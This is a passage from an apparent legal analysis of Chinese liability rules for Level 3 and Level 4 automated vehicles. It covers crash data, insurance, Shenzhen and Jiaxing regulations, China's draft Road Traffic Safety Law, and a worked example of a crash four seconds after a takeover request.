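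Exact times are particularly useful when a crash follows a takeover request. Records might show that the system issued the request at 14:03:10, the driver touched the wheel at 14:03:13 and the crash happened at 14:03:14. These times show that the driver had four seconds to act, but not whether that was enough or why the system hadn't detected the problem sooner. To answer those questions, the court will usually need an expert to examine the software and sensors.

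A recommended industry-group standard, T/CTS 30-2025, guides police in investigating crashes of vehicles at Level 3 and above. Xinjiang's testing rules of September 2026 require data recording under GB 44497-2024 and cover responsibility for evidence. The police will therefore often have access to the data first, and an injured person may need a court order to see all of it.

A court can use the safety case to help interpret the recorder's data. Suppose the recorder shows that the car failed to detect a lorry parked across its lane. If the manufacturer claimed in its safety case that the system could handle parked lorries, the court can check the evidence for that claim. If the manufacturer instead listed them as a remaining risk and accepted it, the court can ask whether that was reasonable.

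A detailed safety case can help the manufacturer by showing careful work and good reasons for a difficult decision, but it can also hurt the manufacturer by proving that it knew about the danger. Every car has some remaining risks, so knowing about one does not mean knowing that the car is defective. Still, lawyers may advise engineers to write less. MIIT's check that the file is complete should discourage this, because a company that leaves out a known danger may lose market access.

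### Who pays in the access pilot, Shenzhen and Beijing

In the access pilot, if the automated system was active during a crash, insurance pays first and Article 76 determines how the parties divide the rest. The operator pays the pilot vehicle's share and can recover the money from the manufacturer, the developer of the driving system, a provider of infrastructure or equipment, or the safety officer, if they were at fault. If the system was not active, the ordinary rules apply.

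This is easier for an injured person, who can deal with one company instead of finding out which of five caused the crash. The injured person can still bring a product-liability claim against the manufacturer, because an administrative guide cannot take away a right under the Civil Code.

The pilot's rules on missing data are much stricter than the Supreme People's Court's. A manufacturer or operator that fails to provide the required crash information, or provides it late without good reason, is responsible for the crash. This gives companies a strong incentive to preserve the records, but it could make a company pay for a crash it did not cause.

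Traffic fines work differently from compensation. The police normally penalise the safety officer for a violation, but if they establish that the driving system caused it, they deal with the company or other party concerned. If a crash kills or seriously injures someone, the police and other agencies investigate in more depth, which can lead to criminal charges.

Shenzhen's 2022 regulations set a similar order for private vehicles. Under Article 53, if an intelligent connected vehicle has a driver and the vehicle's side is liable, the driver pays. If a fully automated vehicle has no driver, the owner or manager pays. Article 54 lets whoever paid claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the harm. It would be sensible for owners or managers to also pay first for the Level 4 vehicles that have been able to run without a driver since July 2026.

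For Level 3, this puts the initial burden on the person in the driver's seat even when the system was driving. Shenzhen also requires that person to monitor the road, which makes personal fault easier to show than under a rule that allows the driver to look away.

Beijing's regulations must conform to national law, so the national rules on traffic crashes and defective products are still the starting point for a claim by anyone injured by an automated vehicle there.

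### A crash four seconds after a takeover request

Imagine a private Level 3 car with market access under GB 44721-2026, driving at 80 km/h on an expressway outside Shenzhen in 2028, with today's liability laws still in force. The system encounters unexpected roadworks and asks the owner, who is in the driver's seat, to take over. At that moment a van is 33 metres ahead and travelling at 50 km/h. Neither the system nor the owner brakes, and four seconds later the car hits the van.

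The van driver did nothing wrong and has losses of 700,000 yuan: 500,000 for disability and lost income, 150,000 for treatment and 50,000 for the van. Compulsory insurance pays its maximum of 200,000, which leaves 500,000. The owner also has a commercial policy that covers up to 300,000.

The van driver first claims against the owner. The police would probably hold the Level 3 car fully responsible, since it ran into a vehicle ahead. The owner replies that the system was still driving and that four seconds was too short to take over, and can point to the ten-second minimum in the 2024 standard, during which the system has to keep driving.

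If the court holds the car's side as a whole responsible for the bad driving, the commercial insurer pays 300,000 yuan and the owner owes the remaining 200,000. The owner can claim the 200,000 from the manufacturer if the car was defective, and the insurer may try to recover what it paid. If the court instead requires a personal mistake by the owner and finds none, the van driver has to seek the full 500,000 from the manufacturer.

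The first outcome is more likely, because the Supreme People's Court's commentary addresses liability between the parties to the crash before liability within each side. This outcome is hard on the owner, who may have used the system exactly as the manufacturer intended. The owner's position would be worse under Shenzhen's monitoring duty, or if the owner had been asleep and failed to respond for 14 seconds.

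Pi argues that, without special legislation, a person in the driver's seat who fails to take over, or takes over too late to change the outcome, does not commit a traffic crime. This argument concerns only criminal law, so an owner who committed no crime could still owe compensation.

The claim against the manufacturer depends on why the car did not brake. Suppose the recorder and an expert examination show that the system stopped responding to traffic as soon as it issued the request. If the final standard still requires the system to keep driving while it waits, the car violated the standard, which makes it defective under Article 46.

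The van driver also has to show that the breach caused the crash. The car was gaining on the van at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. If it had braked at 3 metres per second squared, it would have matched the van's speed after closing the gap by about 12 metres, leaving more than 20 metres between them. The manufacturer should therefore lose. It could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, since a simple track test with a slower vehicle ahead would have revealed it.

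Now suppose the system kept driving and had passed every required test. It failed to brake because the van was carrying a large mirror that reflected the empty road behind the car. On the narrow reading of Article 46, the manufacturer wins by presenting its evidence of compliance. On the broad reading, the van driver can argue that an attentive person would have noticed the van and that the car was therefore unreasonably dangerous.

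The manufacturer might then argue, and would have to prove, that nobody could have discovered the problem before the car went on sale. If its own safety case mentions reflective loads, or if researchers had already published tests with mirrors, the defence should fail. If the failure arose from a combination of conditions that no known method could have found, the defence might succeed, and the owner's side would bear the loss.

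| What the evidence shows | Likely result of the claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| The car broke the standard, and this caused the crash | The claim succeeds |
| The car broke an unrelated rule, such as one on the manual | The claim fails unless another defect caused the crash |
| The car passed its tests but missed a van that an attentive driver would have seen | The claim fails on the narrow reading; on the broad one it succeeds unless nobody could have discovered the defect |
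| The car met the standard, and an attentive driver would also have crashed | The claim probably fails |

The owner and the manufacturer might also share responsibility. Suppose the owner slept through 14 seconds of the request, and the system neither detected this nor began to stop the car. If a court put 70% of the responsibility on the manufacturer and 30% on the owner, the manufacturer would owe 350,000 of the 500,000 yuan left after compulsory insurance. The owner would owe 150,000, which the commercial policy would cover.

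## How would the draft Road Traffic Safety Law change responsibility?

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations that occur while their automated systems are driving. It would leave the rules on compensating crash victims almost unchanged, although some press reports have treated violations and compensation as one reform.

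### A first draft with no start date

The present law dates from 2003, and the legislature has made only three limited amendments to it. Government agencies consulted the public on broader changes in 2015 and 2021, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), a preview of the legislature's August session. The 2021 version had one provision on automated vehicles, while the current 170-article draft has a chapter on them, Articles 95 to 103.

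Justice Minister He Rong presented the draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for its first reading on 25 August 2026. The legislature published the text on 28 August and took comments until 26 September. The committee met again from 2 to 6 November, but the agenda Xinhua published does not include the draft. As of early December, the text is still a first-reading draft. NPC Observer expects it to pass after three readings, so it is unlikely to become law before 2027. The last article leaves blank the date the law takes effect.

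### What the new chapter covers

Article 95 defines an automated vehicle as one that, within its design operating conditions, continuously performs the whole dynamic driving task in place of a driver. A car that only assists its driver counts as an ordinary vehicle, and so does an automated vehicle while its system is off. A car could therefore change legal category several times on one trip.

Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, welcomed this distinction in an interview with China Youth Daily's Liu Yan (2026, *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*). Zheng said some drivers had trusted driver assistance too much and failed to take over in an emergency, and that a clear legal line should help prevent exaggerated advertising.

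However, the draft's definition covers both Level 3 and Level 4 without distinguishing between them, and the chapter has no rule on how quickly a Level 3 user must respond to a takeover request. It also doesn't settle what the user may do while the system is driving. Article 142 would punish phone calls and video-watching that hinder safe driving and cause a crash. According to Zheng, the user has no driving task while the system is running, so this penalty should not apply, but a police officer could read the article differently.

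Under Article 96, an automated vehicle would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before its maker or importer could obtain market access. Once the owner had registered the car, the system could drive within its design operating conditions, and the company would have to make activation impossible outside them. If a system were designed only for expressways, for example, the company would have to prevent activation on city streets rather than just warn against it in the manual.

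The draft would ban altering the automated driving function without permission. Suppose a workshop charges 30,000 yuan to unlock a system for use on roads it was not designed for. Under Article 157, the workshop would forfeit the money and pay a fine of two to ten times that amount, or 60,000 to 300,000 yuan. If the car could not be restored to its original condition, it would be scrapped.

Under the chapter, police could also retrieve the vehicle's records and commission an expert examination after a crash with the system active, and the company would have to cooperate. Article 100 would require the company to supply data for investigations of traffic violations as well. The draft sets no specific penalty for refusing, whereas in the access pilot a company that withholds crash data is responsible for the crash.

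Article 99 requires compulsory insurance for automated vehicles but leaves the details to the State Council. It also encourages manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial cover. Premiums for ordinary cars depend partly on past crashes and violations, but it would make little sense to raise an owner's premium because of how the system drove. To set premiums for automated vehicles, insurers would need records for each driving system, and manufacturers hold most of them.

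Under Article 101, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) would work with other ministries to assess the road-safety risks of automated functions. If a system posed such a risk, the competent authority would order the company to suspend or end its use, and to recall or repair the cars as the law requires. The draft does not specify how serious the risk must be, and the ministries would need a threshold because every driving system carries some risk.

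Article 102 would require companies to train owners and managers, supply plain manuals and videos, and describe the operating conditions truthfully. Advertising that went beyond those conditions would be illegal.

### Article 97 and the burden of proof

If an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule while its system is active, Article 97 would make the manufacturer or importer answer to the police. A company that believes the violation had nothing to do with the automated function would have to prove it.

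The Chinese wording, *jieshou chuli*, roughly means "to accept being dealt with". The draft uses the same phrase for owners and drivers who have to settle a ticket. English reports translate it differently. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the company as "responsible for handling" the violation, while MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as responsible for the violation itself. In either version, the company takes the driver's place in the police procedure.

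The police would first have to establish that a violation occurred and that the system was active. If the car crossed a solid line while the system was active, the manufacturer might argue that the owner had pulled at the steering wheel. It would have to show this from its records, and if the records were missing or ambiguous, it would still be responsible for the violation. This rule is reasonable because the manufacturer designed the system and can interpret its data far more easily than the owner can. The manufacturer could much more easily show that it was not responsible for a violation such as a deliberately covered number plate.

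The burden of proof does not clearly cover whether the system was on in the first place. An owner who insists that it was driving may depend on data from a company that would benefit from showing it was off, so reliable recorders would matter even for minor tickets.

Roadside cameras add a practical problem because an ordinary photograph does not show whether a person or an automated driving system was driving. Under Article 120, the police would notify the registered owner within five days of entering a violation in their system, and the owner would have 30 days to respond. The blue-green lamps in MIIT's draft lighting standard might help if cameras could detect them. Otherwise, the owner would probably have to report that the automated driving system was on, and the police would have to check with the manufacturer.

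The draft has no procedure for passing a ticket from one party to the other. The Ministry of Public Security would lead the writing of detailed rules, according to Zhang Cong's report in People's Daily, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026).

Those rules would also have to set penalties for manufacturers, since the ordinary fines in Article 130, 50 to 200 yuan or up to 500 in serious cases, are for drivers, owners and managers. If the same amounts applied to manufacturers, a software fault that led 50,000 cars to commit one 200-yuan violation each would cost 10 million yuan. A single fine would matter little to a large carmaker, which has no driving licence to lose. The power to suspend a system under Article 101 gives the carmaker a much stronger reason to fix it.

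### The owner pays in Jiaxing

In Jiaxing, a city in Zhejiang province, Article 21 of the local rules instead has the police proceed against the vehicle's owner or manager.

This is easier to administer, because the police already know who owns the car. It also works fairly well for a robotaxi company that owns its fleet and can change the routes or improve maintenance. But a private owner cannot change how the system drives. Recovering a 200-yuan fine from the manufacturer would take more effort than the money was worth, so owners would tend to pay for the manufacturer's mistakes.

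Article 97 has the opposite weakness, since it could hold a carmaker responsible for an operator's mistake. A robotaxi company may run cars that another firm built, using software from a third. If the operator doesn't clean a sensor and the car runs a red light, the police would pursue the carmaker. The carmaker could hardly prove that the violation had nothing to do with the automated function, since the dirty sensor was part of the system. It would have to recover the cost from the operator under their contract.

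If the legislature enacts Article 97 as drafted, Jiaxing's rule will have to give way where the two conflict, because local regulations must conform to national law. Article 169 would let provincial legislatures set exact fines within the national ranges, but it would not let them choose a different party to fine.

### Why a violation is different from damages

A fine punishes a breach of traffic rules and is paid to the state, while damages are paid to the injured person and depend on the loss. Either can be owed without the other.

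The draft deals with damages in a separate chapter. Article 91 repeats the current rules almost word for word, including the fault rule for crashes between motor vehicles. Article 93 requires the manufacturers and sellers of defective vehicles and parts to pay compensation "according to law", meaning under existing product liability law. Neither article makes a manufacturer pay damages simply because its automated driving system was active.

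*China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) presents the change as covering both violations and crashes at Level 3, but the draft text supports this only for violations. The summary in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* more precisely refers to responsibility for traffic violations.

The existing rules assume a human driver who can be at fault. Zheng thinks it is inappropriate to pursue that person after a crash if the system was driving, and sees this as the broader principle behind Article 97. Zheng also expects the article to ease buyers' worries. The principle is a good reason to reform the law on damages too, but the draft does not do so, so a buyer reassured by Article 97 could still face a claim for several hundred thousand yuan.

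The article might help that buyer indirectly. Police findings on the cause of a crash often rest on traffic violations. If the police had dealt with the manufacturer over the violation that caused the crash, the owner could more easily argue that they made no personal mistake, though a court would still have to apply the civil rules.

### How the draft fits with the standard

GB 44721-2026 regulates the product, while the draft mainly regulates its use on the road. The draft would also reinforce the standard, since Zhang reports that it bans the production, import and sale of vehicles that fail mandatory national standards. Under Article 151, MIIT would handle penalties for carmakers that ignore national safety standards when building an approved model. The fine for selling an unapproved model, currently three to five times the value of the goods, would fall to one to three times.

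| Matter | GB 44721-2026 | Draft law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | Three checks on safety | A test of obedience to traffic rules | Some track tests may overlap |
| Operating conditions | The system keeps checking them | The company prevents activation outside them | The rules complement each other |
| Training | Users | Owners and managers | The draft's duty leaves out someone who borrows the car |
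| The person at Level 3 | The system checks that the person can take over | No specific duty to respond | A gap |
| Faults after sale | The manufacturer manages safety | Authorities can suspend the system | No shared threshold for action |
| Automated parking | Excluded | Covered on roads and in public car parks if the system does all the driving | The separate parking standard is still a draft |

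The mandatory standard for the traffic-rules test may not take effect until about July 2028. If the law takes effect earlier, companies will need to pass a test whose mandatory method does not yet apply, unless MPS issues interim rules.

It is also unclear whether models already on sale would need to pass the test. Article 96 ties the test to an application for market access, so a model approved earlier would seem to be exempt. But in Zhang's account of the minister's speech, automated vehicles may use the road only after passing the test and registering. On that wording, an approved model might have to pass the test before new buyers could drive it.

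Emergency stops create a more awkward conflict. The standard requires a Level 3 system to stop the car safely if its user does not respond, which on a motorway might mean using the emergency lane. Article 142 would punish unlawful use of that lane, and also stopping in a traffic lane if this causes a crash. A manufacturer could therefore be penalised for a manoeuvre the standard requires. The police would probably excuse it, since Article 120 allows them to cancel a recorded violation for a legitimate reason such as avoiding an emergency, but an express exception would be safer.

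The draft's chapter on automated vehicles does not assign anyone the driver's duties after a breakdown or crash when a car has no driver. Articles 83 and 85 give drivers duties such as moving passengers to safety and helping the injured. A warning sign must also stand at least 150 metres behind a car that has broken down on a motorway. Shanghai's rule on sending staff to stranded cars fills part of the gap, but only for tests and demonstrations in that city.

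### The van crash under the draft

Suppose the draft had become law before the imagined crash of 2028, in which a Level 3 car hit a slower van four seconds after issuing a takeover request. Because the system was still active, the manufacturer rather than the owner would be responsible for any traffic violation, such as failing to keep a safe distance. To avoid responsibility, the manufacturer would have to prove that the violation was unrelated to its system, for example because the owner had pressed the accelerator.

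The van driver's claim for 700,000 yuan would change much less. If the insurance limits stayed the same, the owner would most likely still owe 200,000 yuan after both insurers had paid, and would still have to show that the car was defective to recover it from the manufacturer. Better police access to the data should make a defect easier to prove.

The ticket could have gone to the owner instead if the owner had taken the wheel after three seconds and the car had hit the van one second later, because the system would no longer have been active at impact. Read strictly, the draft would treat the car as an ordinary vehicle from the moment of takeover, even though the system had created the danger. The detailed rules could prevent this by basing responsibility on when the violation began, or by treating the system as active for a few seconds after the handover.

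If investigators found that the software stopped responding to traffic whenever it issued a takeover request, the authorities could use Article 101 to suspend the software in every car that had it. The suspension would protect other drivers long before a court decided who owed the van driver the remaining 200,000 yuan.
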